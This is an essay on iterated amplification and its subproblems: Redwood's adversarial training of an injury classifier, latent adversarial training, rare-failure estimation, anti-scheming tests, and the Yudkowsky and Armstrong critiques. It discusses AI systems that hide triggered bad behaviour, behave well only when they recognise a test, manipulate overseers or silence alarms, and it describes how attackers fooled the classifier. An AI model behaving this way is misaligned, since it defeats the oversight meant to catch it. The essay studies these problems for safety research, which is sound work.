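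The researchers first trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled examples of fan fiction. Contractors then attacked it in three rounds, and the researchers retrained it on the results. The contractors first wrote 1,492 misleading examples by hand. GPT-3 paraphrased these into 12,514 more. Finally, the contractors produced another 4,904 using a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and suggested replacements that would lower its estimate of injury.

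On ordinary stories, most of the reduction in injurious sentences came from a very strict cut-off. The system rejected any sentence to which the classifier gave more than about a 0.2% chance of containing an injury. This ruled out more than half of all proposals, but readers still found the accepted sentences almost as good as unfiltered ones. In a preprint of May 2022, Ziegler and colleagues estimated that the cut-off reduced the share of injurious sentences from about 2.4% to 0.003% before any adversarial training. Adversarial training then made no measurable difference. The original and final classifiers each missed two of the 2,447 injurious examples in a test set.

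Adversarial training did make deliberate attacks slower, as the average time to find a successful one shows:

| | Original classifier | Final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Contractors with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The remaining failures also seemed less severe, though this is based on one researcher's ratings of ten examples per classifier. The examples that fooled the final classifier fooled earlier versions nearly as well, so the training had probably not created many new weaknesses.

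A commenter had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude and pointed out that the first doubling is probably the easiest. In Christiano's example, each failure takes twice as long to find as the one before, so removing a single failure doubles the time needed to find the next. The experiment doesn't show that failures follow this pattern, but its result is what one would expect early in such a series.

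In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (September 2022), the team corrected its earlier account. It had aimed to build a system that, as far as it could tell, never produced an injury, and had fallen well short. It regretted that its first announcement had given a misleading impression. The team had also reported in the preprint that the tool made contractors ten times as fast at finding failures, but in the later head-to-head comparison they were less than twice as fast.

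Follow-up experiments made the classifier look even weaker. A researcher using the tool took about 40 minutes to write a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, followed by a string of phrases about patrol boats. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury, low enough to pass. A reader found that GPT-3 recognised the injury when working through the text step by step. Nate Thomas, a co-author of the study, replied that this was unsurprising because the sentence was an attack on a different model. He said the relevant test was how easily someone could attack GPT-3 with the same tools.

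The team suspected that much of the apparent gain came from the classifier learning to recognise its attackers' style, without becoming safer elsewhere. Most of the contractors' examples were borderline cases, so the classifier never trained on anything as blatant as the exploding eyes. The researchers also updated it only once while collecting attacks with the tool, so contractors could repeat tricks that worked. They did not regard the project as good evidence that adversarial training fails, because better choices might have given a better result.

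Their most important criticism of the task was that a model could overlook an injury because it didn't understand the sentence, however hard it tried. Most of these failures were therefore benign in Christiano's terms. A larger classifier would have made fewer of them, but that would have shown nothing about alignment. The team proposed to study catastrophes that require competence, such as hacking into a data centre and feeding false information to its operators. An agent can avoid those by not attempting them, so avoiding them is the kind of easy property that Christiano had in mind when he defended verification.

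Greater ability will not necessarily make a system more robust. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, pointed out that even superhuman game-playing systems were highly vulnerable to adversarial attack.

The 2024 study *Sleeper Agents* found that adversarial training could teach models with planted triggers to hide their bad behaviour better instead of removing it. Both this study and Redwood's used far weaker models than those of 2026, but they show how training can stop an attack from working without removing the weakness it exploits.

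### Changing the agent's internal state

Latent adversarial training implements Christiano's suggestion that the adversary should alter the agent's internal computation. While a network processes an ordinary input, the adversary makes small changes to the numbers that pass between the network's layers, looking for changes that cause bad behaviour. The network is then trained to behave well despite them.

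The method could help with triggers that nobody can construct. If an agent behaves badly when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, recognising them must change its internal state in some way that leads to the bad behaviour. An adversary might find that change directly, without factoring the number. In experiments in 2024, the method weakened some planted triggers that the trainers were assumed not to know.

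The right limit on the adversary is as hard to set as Christiano expected. An adversary that can make only tiny changes may never reach the state that the trigger produces, while one that can make large changes can produce states that no real input would cause, and training against those states makes the agent less capable. A planted trigger may also leave a simpler trace than a plan the agent developed itself, so success on planted triggers is only partial evidence about deception.

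### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

On Redwood's test set of 100,033 examples, the best classifier made only one fewer mistake than the worst. The team estimated that finding one failure of the original classifier by random sampling would take about 30,000 labelled examples and cost about $10,000, compared with about $8 for a contractor using the tool. But finding a failure with the tool doesn't show how common such failures are.

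Wu and Hilton took up this problem at the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), they tested two kinds of method on small language models. The methods aim to estimate how often a model produces a particular output on a precisely defined range of inputs, even when the output is too rare to appear in a random sample.

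Importance sampling searches for inputs that make a model fail, then corrects the estimated failure rate for having searched. Suppose one input in a billion makes the model fail. If researchers make such inputs a million times as common in their sample, they will see about one failure per thousand inputs, and they can divide that rate by a million to estimate the true rate.

Activation extrapolation can estimate how often a model will fail without finding a failure. A language model gives every possible next token a score and can output the token with the highest one. Researchers record these scores on ordinary inputs, fit a probability distribution to them, and calculate how often a rare token that counts as a failure would score highest. For instance, if that token's score is on average six standard deviations below the highest score, and the gap follows a normal distribution, the model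 will output it about once in a billion inputs.

Wu and Hilton found that both kinds of method did better than random sampling and that importance sampling did best. They also explained that ordinary adversarial training corrects an agent on failures somebody has found, while training to reduce the estimated probability of failure can in principle correct it for failures nobody has produced.

However, the method that did better in their tests has to search for failing inputs, so it has the same trouble with RSA-2048 as an ordinary adversary. Extrapolation avoids the search but assumes that scores on ordinary inputs give some indication of what happens on extreme ones. A deceptive agent's scores might look entirely normal until the trigger appears. Wu and Hilton concluded that stronger worst-case guarantees would need new methods.

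*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses outputs with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. Its method breaks a rare event into a series of less rare steps, much as a one-in-a-billion chance could be estimated from nine successive steps that each have a one-in-ten chance. The paper also introduces a scoring rule for comparing estimates, because an estimate that is too low can hide a real danger, while one that is too high wastes auditors' time on false alarms. Ziegler and colleagues had suggested methods that break rare events into steps in 2022.

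*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) keeps the input fixed and estimates how often an AI agent's varying outputs would include a rare event. The method suits failures that happen by chance, but it would not reveal a trigger unless the chosen input already contained it.

All three papers estimate the probability of an event defined beforehand, such as a certain token scoring highest. To estimate the chance of malign failures, the planner would also need a definition of sabotage that a computer could apply to billions of cases. Her estimate would hold only for the range of inputs she had specified. If the standard ticketing system changed, an event with a one-in-a-billion chance could become routine.

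### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may also realise that it is being tested for deception. If it wants to pass, it can then behave well whether or not training has changed its aims.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, trained reasoning models to consult written rules against covert actions before deciding what to do. Covert actions became much rarer in tests, including tests unlike those used in training, but they did not disappear. Statements that the model might be taking a test also became more common in the models' reasoning, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness itself reduced covert actions.

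To see how much this could distort a result, suppose, with invented figures, that a model acts covertly 10% of the time when it thinks a situation is real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20% of tests before training and 80% afterwards, the measured rate of covert action falls from 8% to 2%, although the rate in real situations is still 10%. In the actual study, awareness may account for only part of the improvement, but the measured rates alone are not enough to determine how large a part.

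More realistic tests would help, though a capable agent may keep finding small differences between training and real use. Hubinger had suggested using transparency tools to read the agent's beliefs about whether it was in training. Operators could then release the agent only into situations it could not tell apart from training, or train it to ignore the differences. The earlier calculation for agents that cannot distinguish training from release would then apply, so a long, clean training record would be evidence of how the agent would behave after release. The chance of failure would still be n/(m + n + 1), which is low only while the agent's work after release remains much shorter than its training.

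## Which subproblem presupposes which

Solving any one of these subproblems requires assuming something about the others. Worst-case training, for example, depends on an overseer who can recognise sabotage. Suppose an adversary finds an input on which the agent recommends a signalling system that it could later take over. To train against that recommendation, the planner's team must first understand what is wrong with it, so the team must know whatever the agent knows about the signals. But the team consists mostly of copies of an earlier agent, and the planner can trust those copies only if worst-case training succeeded on that earlier agent.

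### What each part requires

Wei Dai asked Christiano whether informed oversight was just another name for worst-case training. Dai was thinking of a network that contains an inner optimiser, a part that searches for ways to achieve its own goal, and had assumed that adversarial training, verification and transparency would deal with it. Christiano answered that these techniques need informed oversight first, and that informed oversight also matters for getting good behaviour from reinforcement learning. For example, an AI that copies a painting causes no catastrophe, but a reward that fails to detect the copying still trains the AI to copy.

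Under imitation, only inner alignment still needs informed oversight, so Evan Hubinger wanted to use two training signals. The first trains the agent to predict the amplified team's answers. The second checks that the agent is transparent and is doing what it appears to do, so the agent could game only this one. Wei Dai said this arrangement would make him much more optimistic. But he believed that Christiano and Ought planned to use reinforcement learning for the answers too, in which case the agent could exploit any flaw in how the team evaluates them. Hubinger mostly agreed, and said he was more sceptical than Christiano about moving away from imitation.

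As Christiano explained in 2016, security amplification cannot replace informed oversight, even though a team that nobody can fool should be safe from its own agent. Security amplification has to run for many rounds, and only distillation, which itself needs informed oversight, keeps the number of calls manageable. If each group consults 100 copies, and each copy is itself such a group, ten rounds without distillation take 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, calls for one answer. With distillation, the group makes 100 calls to a fast agent in each round.

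Christiano expected a single mechanism to solve both capability amplification and security amplification. If "capability" is read broadly, capability amplification includes security amplification. He kept them apart because two weaker claims are easier to test than one strong claim, and because either might be possible without the other. He thought reliability amplification probably needed a completely different mechanism. Voting could therefore improve reliability even if splitting up questions failed, but a flaw in meta-execution would damage both capability and security.

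Reliability matters for inspection as well as for ordinary answers. Alex Zhu, who wrote *Paul’s research agenda FAQ*, points out that an overseer whose evaluations are unreliable cannot ensure that the new agent is corrigible. The main dependencies are these:

| Dependency | Reason | Stated by | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning needs informed oversight | Otherwise actions that only look good earn high rewards | Christiano | Argument, and experiments in which reward rose while accuracy fell |
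| Adversarial training needs informed oversight | The overseer has to recognise a malign action | Christiano | Argument |
| Imitation needs informed oversight, but only for inner alignment | An agent can copy answers and still have other aims | Christiano | Argument |
| Informed oversight needs amplification | The overseer must know everything the agent knows | Christiano | Argument |
| Worst-case training needs amplification | Understanding an agent probably takes more intelligence than the agent has | Christiano | Argument |
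| Security amplification needs informed oversight | Repeating it cheaply requires distillation | Christiano | Argument |
| Capability amplification needs reliability amplification | Each round multiplies rare failures | Christiano | Arithmetic, for independent failures |
| Reliability amplification needs security amplification | A vote cannot remove failures that all copies share | A commenter on the AI Alignment Forum | Arithmetic, and experiments with language models |
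| Security amplification needs reliability amplification | A fatal phrase may still turn up by chance | Christiano | Argument |
| Informed oversight needs a secure overseer | Training may find flaws in her judgment | Wei Dai | Argument |
| Informed oversight needs a reliable overseer | A failed inspection can let a malign agent through | *Paul’s research agenda FAQ* | Argument |

No entry is supported by a complete proof. The arithmetic is sound, but it applies to real agents only if their failures follow the assumed pattern. The experiments tested ordinary mistakes and inflated scores, but the scheme must also handle agents that deliberately work against their operators.

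Reliability amplification and security amplification depend on each other, but this is harmless because a designer can alternate between them. The circular dependency involving worst-case training is more troubling.

### The circle, round by round

A trustworthy agent needs worst-case training, worst-case training needs an informed overseer, and an informed overseer consists of copies of a trustworthy agent. Stated like this, the argument assumes its conclusion. The circle disappears if the agents come from different rounds:

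1. The planner trains a first agent, A[1], that is simple enough for her to understand with good interpretability tools.
2. She and many copies of A[1] oversee the training of A[2]. Together they know everything A[2] knows about its actions, so they can recognise unacceptable behaviour.
3. Worst-case training with this overseer makes A[2] trustworthy.
4. She and many copies of A[2] oversee the training of A[3], and so on.

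Each agent depends on the one before it, and no agent helps inspect itself. This induction holds only if the first agent is trustworthy, each new agent knows only a little more than the last, and errors do not build up from round to round.

*Paul's research agenda FAQ* suggests starting with a question-answering system that has learned from all of Wikipedia. Designers could limit how long it reflects on each answer, so that it couldn't do anything dangerous without their noticing. This makes the first condition plausible, but a system that is harmless because it has little time to think may behave differently with more time, so worst-case training is needed in the first round too.

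An invented scale of knowledge illustrates the second condition. Suppose a team can fully understand any agent that knows up to 10% more than the team's individual copies, and each round of training produces an agent that knows 5% more than the last. Each new agent stays within the team's limit, and after 100 rounds the agent knows about 130 times as much as the first one. But if one round produces an agent that is 15% ahead, the team overseeing it cannot judge it properly, and every later team then contains copies of an agent that nobody fully inspected.

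A team may know far more than the agent overall and still miss a faint pattern in network traffic that the agent has noticed. Christiano suggested filling such gaps by having the agent share weights with a second agent that explains the first one's decisions. But this makes oversight partly circular again, because part of the network under inspection also helps to inspect it. If training has made the shared part deceptive, the explanations may be deceptive too.

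### Errors that shrink and errors that grow

An earlier example showed how ruinous answers multiply when a team makes a thousand calls. Small distortions can also accumulate, even if no single answer is ruinous. Let e[n] be the share of an agent's judgments that its operators would object to if they understood them. Suppose the first agent has no such errors, each distillation introduces errors in 0.1% of judgments, and amplification multiplies the inherited share by r:

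e[n+1] = r × e[n] + 0.001.

| What amplification does to inherited errors | After 10 rounds | After 40 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects half of them (r = 0.5) | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Leaves them unchanged (r = 1) | 1% | 4% | 10% |
| Adds a tenth to them (r = 1.1) | 1.6% | 44% | 100% (reached in round 49) |

The result depends much more on r than on the accuracy of each distillation. If r is below 1, the share never exceeds 0.001/(1 − r), however many rounds there are. If r is above 1, making each distillation ten times as accurate only delays the collapse.

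Christiano's idea of a broad basin of attraction amounts to the hope that r is below 1. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* describes corrigibility as alignment combined with extreme caution about whether one is aligned and cautious enough. Such an assistant wants to become better at noticing its own errors. The FAQ also stresses that training rewards each new agent afresh for approved behaviour, so the new agent doesn't merely copy the last one's alignment. This helps, but copies of the previous agent do most of the judging, and any error they share affects the rewards.

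Nobody has measured r for corrigibility. According to the FAQ, it is an open problem whether anyone can prove that the basin exists and that machine-learning systems past some low threshold will enter it and stay there.

The risk from an agent that hides a flaw has to be calculated separately, because caution does not correct an error that the agent tries to preserve. Suppose each round has a 1% chance of producing a deceptive agent that passes inspection and spoils every later round. The chance of completing 100 rounds without producing one is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For that chance to reach 95%, the risk per round must fall to about 1 in 2,000. The broad basin protects against drift, but only informed oversight and worst-case training protect against a deceptive agent.

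### Whether training moves in small steps

Hubinger proposed searching through earlier versions of an agent for the last one the overseer could still understand. He assumed that training would be slow and continuous, so that an amplified version of some earlier model could always inspect the current one. He said he would be fairly surprised if future methods were not smooth in this way.

Christiano had put a similar argument to Yudkowsky in 2017. He wrote that before anyone tries to align an AI with an IQ of 200, people can build an aligned AI with an IQ of 199. He argued that with gradient descent, intelligence will almost necessarily increase continuously, so the gap between the best trusted system and the one in training should always be small. He thought this was a central feature of the problem that Yudkowsky's arguments for pessimism left out.

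Wei Dai doubted this because people can sometimes optimise things without going through every intermediate step. Algorithms that skip steps must therefore be possible, and researchers or an AI might discover one. Iterated amplification is also meant to stay competitive by using advances in machine learning, so it cannot depend on training methods staying as they are. An overseer who refuses to use a faster method preserves the second condition but may lose to a rival who uses that method.

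He also worried that in the first rounds, when both the overseer and the agent are weak, even a moderately clever training process could outdo them. Hubinger answered that early rounds rely more on the person, who would need tools good enough to understand simple models without help. Wei Dai replied that this assumes the person can look at large parts of the model at once, which an overseer who sees only small fragments, as in meta-execution, could not do. Hubinger thought such a restricted overseer was unlikely to be competitive and preferred to protect a less restricted team by filtering out dangerous inputs. His answer supports the base case but gives up Christiano's proposed method for making the overseer secure.

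The two also disagreed about where attacks on the overseer would come from. Wei Dai had argued that the training process may find the flaws in the overseer's judgment. Hubinger expected the training process to be much less intelligent than the agent, so he worried more about attacks that the agent planned. Wei Dai answered that a process with little intelligence but a lot of computing power could eventually find every possible attack. Hubinger conceded this but said such a search would be slow, so an overseer who inspected the agent throughout training should catch each attack as it developed.

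That defence needs an overseer who is not too easy to exploit. Hubinger thought the overseer didn't have to reach a firm verdict on every model, because she could retrain any model she was unsure about until it became more transparent. He agreed with Wei Dai that ruling out one class of attacks would not be enough for a strong argument. He hoped that a better understanding of transparency would let the overseer accept only models she could confirm were transparent to her.

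The induction needs small steps in the knowledge that bears on the agent's actions, which is a stronger requirement than small steps in the weights. Gradient descent changes the weights by small amounts, but a small change in weights can greatly change what an agent can do. For example, an agent that has slowly learned most of an unfamiliar language may learn the last few rules and suddenly be able to read a whole archive that its overseer cannot.

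### Yudkowsky's challenge

In his May 2018 critique, Yudkowsky questioned both halves of each round. Christiano had described to him a large team whose members each worked for one day and passed around other members' phone numbers, and nobody saw the whole problem. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment about a person who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the language. Even if the replies included a food order, the person could not make it reflect their own taste.

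Yudkowsky argued that a well-meaning copy is just as powerless over a plan it does not understand. His example was Hessian-free optimisation, a technique for training neural networks that has no everyday metaphor. He could not see how workers who might learn algebra in a day could use the technique in a design, except by following the steps of a powerful AI program they did not understand. None of them could then tell whether the design served a good purpose.

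Christiano agreed that aligned parts do not guarantee an aligned whole, but replied that misalignment results from specific optimisation pressures. He wanted to start with agents that did no harmful optimisation, combine them without introducing any, and repeat. He thought the remaining disagreement was about how far people can divide mental work, and he hoped to resolve it by finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results. The absence of harmful optimisation is a more suitable property for the induction to preserve, but someone still has to recognise harmful optimisation when it arises in a group, and Christiano had no general method for that.

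Yudkowsky's objection to distillation concerns side effects that a test of the result cannot detect. In his terms, designers can easily check for X, but they want X and only X. Suppose an AI writes a program to solve Rubik's Cubes. Designers can easily test whether the program solves them, but the test would not reveal that it might also manipulate the computer's memory to send mobile-phone signals.

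Christiano saw exact imitation of a trustworthy person as a real way around this problem, because the copy would have only that person's properties. But any practical copy will be inexact, and the danger depends on how it differs from the original. A copy that is exactly like Christiano but slightly less intelligent is probably still safe, whereas one that people merely cannot distinguish from him may have any property that they cannot detect.

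Yudkowsky also argued that imitating something exactly is harder than outperforming it. A person is much more intelligent than a pocket calculator, but cannot imitate one without pencil and paper. By the same reasoning, an AI that could perfectly imitate a person would need all of that person's abilities in addition to its own. The designers would need to have, and trust, an extremely powerful AI before they could begin. Dividing the process into rounds does not remove this circularity, because it arises in the base case.

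Christiano accepted that perfect imitation was implausible but said his approach did not depend on it. A smarter overseer would detect unwanted side effects through informed oversight, and worst-case techniques would find situations in which the agent was likely to behave badly. Imperfect copies could "mess up all over the place" as long as their mistakes did not lead to harmful optimisation. He told Yudkowsky that if either informed oversight or reliability were proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

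Yudkowsky and Christiano had also discussed training about a million diverse predictors, in the hope that at least one would be honest, and testing them wherever their predictions differed. Yudkowsky objected that this would take a million times as much computation. Christiano agreed that such a slowdown would be fatal. He saw ways to reduce it, but he had become pessimistic about the idea and more hopeful about verification and transparency. This made distillation depend even more on the worst-case techniques.

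In the 2017 exchange, another participant suggested that Yudkowsky would say of the base case that even the first learning system would have to be powerful enough to develop dangerous inner optimisers, and that existing systems would be of little help to an overseer. Christiano answered that the first round needed only an AI less capable than a person and similar in kind to existing systems. He argued that anyone who thought this impossible should therefore be able to say what current systems could not do. He cited AlphaGo Zero as evidence that a long series of systems could improve by learning from stronger versions of themselves.

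Yudkowsky did not think the Go comparison settled the question, because the rules of Go provide an outside test of success. He imagined a Go-playing network that chooses somewhat better moves the longer it runs, up to a point. If designers trained each new network to reproduce the results of running the last one for longer, and never checked who won, the series could not improve beyond that point. Christiano agreed that amplification cannot do better than letting a person think for an unlimited time, but he expected people who thought for long enough to reach good enough answers. So the base case needs a person whose judgment would keep improving, as well as a safe first agent.

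A later commenter wrote that progress in language modelling had made Yudkowsky's doubts about imitation look much weaker than they did in 2018. Fluent imitation evidently does not require superhuman intelligence. But his objection to inexact copies remains, because even text that readers cannot distinguish from a person's is little evidence about the imitator's aims.

### Armstrong's challenge

Stuart Armstrong had little objection to distillation, but argued in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018) that "preserving alignment" is not well defined, because an agent is aligned only for certain tasks and certain powers. A spam filter is safe as long as it cannot influence which messages people send or receive. If it could, the easiest way for it to reduce spam might be to stop people from writing.

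Let T[n] be the tasks that agent A[n] carries out and P[n] the policies it can choose from. Armstrong accepted that designers could probably create a successor that was still aligned on T[n] with the policies in P[n]. But the successor will carry out a larger set of tasks, T[n+1], and choose from a wider set of policies, P[n+1]. The induction requires it to be aligned on T[n+1] with the policies in P[n+1], which alignment on the old tasks does not establish.

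An agent also cannot always judge a small task without knowing the wider context. Armstrong asked whether an AI should kill a pigeon, which might be one of too many in a city or the last male of its species. An agent with a narrow task would need either the whole context or instructions that covered every trade-off. Giving every copy of the agent the whole context would defeat the purpose of dividing the work, and writing complete instructions would be as hard as the original alignment problem.

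Armstrong also described how the loop could unintentionally create manipulative agents. Suppose the planner starts 100 copies with different instructions and stops them all as soon as one produces a plan she likes. Distillation then favours whatever gets her approval fastest. Armstrong expected that after a few more rounds the agents would be very good at manipulating her, and that by then her tools for detecting this would be corrupt too. Stricter checks might only select for agents that look honest. He thought the scheme would take a random walk through possible minds, guided at each step by imperfect local tests.

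Wei Dai replied that Armstrong had overlooked corrigibility, which may tolerate errors better than an attempt to learn the user's values. But the person in the loop must be corrigible too. Armstrong had imagined overseers who distrust later overseers and so manipulate them, and Wei Dai accepted that the scheme would fail if the person was, for instance, a religious fanatic. He also warned that corrigibility might only seem easy to learn.

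*Paul's research agenda FAQ* answers the worry about manipulation by assuming that the overseer is well enough informed, and checks thoroughly enough, to catch subversive reasoning. It concedes that a process with no hostile intent might still lead its operators to almost any conclusion, even if they approved of every step in its reasoning. The FAQ considers this potentially severe but not fatal, because a very capable human assistant could have the same effect, and Christiano does not claim to prevent it. Under this defence, the induction only has to ensure that the agents don't plot against the planner, and she can't rely on them to leave her values unchanged.

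In September 2018 Armstrong returned to the induction, after Christiano had confirmed the definition of "alignment" it required. Under this definition, an aligned agent takes no unaligned actions and assesses the next agent in a way that preserves alignment, including the ability to preserve it further. Armstrong agreed that this property passes from round to round, but found it much less intuitive. The person at the start must ensure that the first agent is safe, that it will correctly assess its successor, that the successor will correctly assess the next one, and so on.

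On this definition the induction step is almost true by construction, so nearly all the difficulty is in the base case. Armstrong thought it likely that any suitable definition would either fail to carry over from one agent to the next or already contain everything that makes an AI friendly, in which case the induction would work but achieve nothing. Christiano's answer depends on corrigibility being simpler than human values, so that a person could give it to a weak agent without first solving the whole problem.

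A participant in the discussion of *Prize for probable problems* also worried that even the first round might fail to preserve alignment in extreme situations, because alignment depends heavily on how an agent acts in them and this is hard to test. Someone replied that the scheme would need corrigibility to be easy to learn and worst-case techniques to prevent catastrophes in unfamiliar situations. They suspected that the techniques could do this but were less confident about them than about corrigibility. So worst-case training has to produce the good behaviour that Armstrong's T[n+1] and P[n+1] require, on tasks and with powers that the earlier agent never had.

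### Removing one part at a time

Without capability amplification, the planner has to judge every agent without help. She can still train an agent on tasks she understands, but once it knows more than she does, she can't reward it in an informed way or recognise its malign actions. Langlois suggested leaving amplification out, arguing that if the final agent is aligned with the person, every agent in the series must already contain her values in some form, so designers might as well extract them from her directly. Another participant answered that distillation starts with a powerful agent that is already trustworthy and only has to make it faster. If somebody could train a trustworthy agent without that starting point, amplification would be unnecessary.

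Removing reliability amplification causes trouble only after several rounds, when failures have become common and inspections fail along with everything else.

Without security amplification, the team keeps the weaknesses it learned from the person. A system trained by pure imitation, with little search, might be about as easy to fool as she is. With reinforcement learning, the search for high scores would probably find those weaknesses, and Christiano would have to give up his hope of making very large searches safe.

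Informed oversight is harder to do without. Without it, reinforcement learning would reward agents for silencing alarms, and an adversary could find a malign action that the overseer would not recognise. Imitation would still provide a sound training signal, but nobody could tell whether the agent had adopted the aims behind the answers or only the answers themselves. Security amplification would also fail in practice, because distillation could no longer safely limit the computation it needs.

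Without worst-case training, every other part could appear to work. The team would be reliable, hard to fool and fully informed about every action it scored, and the new agent could earn a nearly perfect average score. But the agent could still have an unintended goal that no training example revealed. All its copies would then share that goal, and they would make up most of the overseer in the next round.

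## What became of each part after 2019

Christiano withdrew some methods in notes added to his essays and continued work on some of the subproblems under other names. Other parts dropped out of discussion with little explanation. This does not show that anyone refuted them, because researchers also stop writing about a problem when they find a more urgent one or change jobs.

### Amendments and neglect

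Christiano's February 2017 essay listed several ways to make a model behave well outside its training data. One was consensus, or training several models and trusting them only where they agree. In a later note on the essay, he wrote that he had removed consensus from the list and added interpretability and verification. These changes left the problem of worst-case behaviour open. In the note, he also called "learning the right model", another item on the original list, a long shot. He didn't explain why he removed consensus, but he had told Yudkowsky that he was pessimistic about a similar idea.

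He also kept security amplification as a problem. He wrote that meta-execution couldn't work on its own, but said in the same note that the basic approach still seemed plausible. Few people took it up. After the essay was reposted on the AI Alignment Forum in February 2019, a reader searched the related site LessWrong for "security amplification" and "meta-execution" and found one passing reference in the previous three years. The reader wondered whether people no longer thought the problem important, whether it was too hard, or whether there were too few researchers for all the open problems. Someone replied that the approaches sounded like building a bureaucracy out of well-behaved agents, and that it wouldn't necessarily behave well as a whole.

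The reply gives one person's reason for losing interest. *Universality and security amplification* had already raised the issue by listing, among the things the approach needs, an argument that a group behaves corrigibly as long as its members do. Nobody had supplied that argument, though the people in this exchange didn't claim it was impossible. A search for two technical terms would also miss work that used another name for the same problem.

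Work on reliability amplification seems to have stopped without a note saying so. Engineers still use voting among copies of a model to guard against ordinary mistakes, as in the million-step solution to the Towers of Hanoi.

### From OpenAI to the Alignment Research Center

Christiano eventually ran the OpenAI team that worked on aligning language models, and Jan Leike later took over from him. By December 2021, when the podcast host Daniel Filan interviewed him, Christiano was at the Alignment Research Center and described amplification and debate as techniques he had worked on in the past. After years of mostly writing code, he had spent about a year mostly working at whiteboards.

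His new method was to invent a simple story in which an AI trained with the best known techniques would still try to kill everyone. He then looked for an algorithm that would handle that case, then for a new story that the algorithm could not handle. The stories could be quite unrealistic. He reasoned that if a simple algorithm exists that never produces a murderous AI, simple cases are a good way to find it.

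Christiano also told Filan that he thought amplification could only teach an agent tasks that can be broken down, in repeated steps, into tasks a person can do alone. He reasoned that a person trains an agent only when she and her assistants are at least as smart as the agent, so even the hardest task an agent learns can be split into easier tasks, which can be split in turn. He thought the same limit applied to debate and to recursive reward modelling, a DeepMind proposal in which AI assistants help to define the rewards for the next AI. He described this limit as a crude upper bound that other people might dispute.

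Breaking a question into subquestions does not supply knowledge that comes from data. No series of subquestions gives the height of the Eiffel Tower unless somebody checks, whereas a neural network absorbs the figure during training. In principle, a large team could read all the training data and draw its own conclusions, but amplification also requires the trained agent to be able to carry out each subtask. An agent that knows the tower's height may not know how to find it in an encyclopedia.

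As a remedy, Christiano proposed imitative generalization, which Beth Barnes, his co-author on the debate experiments, explained in a separate article. Ordinary training adjusts a network until it predicts well. In imitative generalization, the designers would use the same kind of search to produce a reference manual for people. They would ask people to trust the manual and use it for a task such as predicting the next word of a web page, and would adjust it until the people's predictions were as good as possible.

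For the tram planner, the manual might include how far ridership falls during a strike. She and her team could then use that fact to split up the rest of the question. They would no longer have to derive everything from what an unaided person knows, and the search for facts would run alongside the splitting of questions.

Christiano thought the method would fail if the manual had to be ordinary text. A network with a billion parameters might contain a simulation of moving atoms. Printed at 500 numbers to a page, the parameters would fill two million pages, and searching over manuals of that size would be much harder than training the network. Even with such a manual, a reader would have to find the people among the atoms. Skills are also hard to write down. An image classifier may have learned that a particular curve often belongs to a book, but a description of that curve in words would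 be long and hard to search for.

Because of these limits, Christiano no longer expected splitting up work to be enough by itself. It could still be useful, since even people with a manual would divide the work. By the time of the interview, Ought had turned to Elicit, and Christiano was on Ought's board.

### Low stakes and high stakes

Informed oversight and worst-case training continued, but Christiano now preferred to separate problems by how much damage a single decision could do.

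In a low-stakes setting, no individual decision can cause a catastrophe. Suppose an agent sets each week's tram timetable and does badly when a new line opens. Passengers wait longer for a while, but the new data goes into the next round of training, and the timetables improve if the training signal is good. The remaining problem is informed oversight, which here means telling a good timetable from one that only looks good.

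The problem of worst-case training arises in high-stakes settings, where one decision can do irreversible harm. Researchers can study this problem by assuming that the overseer can recognise a catastrophe, then trying to build an agent that never causes one. Christiano's example was a system that decides to start killing people once in every quadrillion decisions.

The division is close to the distinction between outer and inner alignment, but Christiano found it clearer because "low stakes" is a fact about the world in which the agent works. A researcher who instead assumes that an agent will adopt whatever objective it was trained on may produce a solution that depends almost entirely on that assumption. Christiano didn't expect the eventual solution to consist of one technique for each half.

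Assuming low stakes also lets researchers study informed oversight before anyone has solved worst-case training. In a complete scheme, informed oversight still depends on worst-case training, because the planner would eventually use the agent for decisions she could not reverse.

### Separating what an agent knows from what it wants

At the Center, Christiano looked for ways to keep an AI's knowledge and discard any harmful aims that came with it. He described an imaginary system that starts with some facts, applies rules to derive more, and takes whichever action it concludes will get its reward button pressed. He wanted training to produce a system that used the same facts and rules to answer people's questions.

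Amplification and debate still had a role here. The tenth step of a chain of reasoning is hard to judge in isolation, but much easier for someone who already knows the facts from the first nine. People who followed the reasoning this way could reward the system for accurate and useful answers, then use those answers to score a faster agent. Christiano preferred this to having people carry out the system's instructions, because he still wanted the result to be competitive.

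The method becomes much harder if the AI represents the world in terms that people do not use, such as atoms. This problem led to the Center's work on eliciting latent knowledge. Christiano's group considered adding consistency checks to the training objective, since people may notice that two reports contradict each other even when they cannot verify either one. People also know that a bark usually means a dog is nearby, so when the model reports a bark, it should usually report a dog nearby too.

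Since a model might pass such checks for the wrong reason, the group looked for objectives that depended on why it passed. In an extreme case, a single weight in the network might link barks to dogs, which would be a much simpler explanation than a complicated coincidence in the input. The objective would favour the simpler explanation. Christiano said that none of the early versions quite worked and that he did not know whether the research would lead anywhere.

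This continues informed oversight, but the trained model now has to report the information it has, rather than a large team having to work it out. The Center's later work on estimating rare outputs belongs to the high-stakes half.

### Planners and supervisors

Alignment researchers came to group amplification with debate as "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI on tasks that people find hard to evaluate. Christiano told Filan that he was still interested in the basic loop of amplification, a gradual process in which AI systems help people answer harder questions and the answers help train better systems.

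In December 2022 he discussed the idea with Gabriel Alfour of the company Conjecture, which published the exchange. He suggested discussing, among other topics, how likely particular measures were to work, and he named iterated amplification, interpretability, adversarial training and theoretical work. He probably would not have included iterated amplification if he had considered it refuted.

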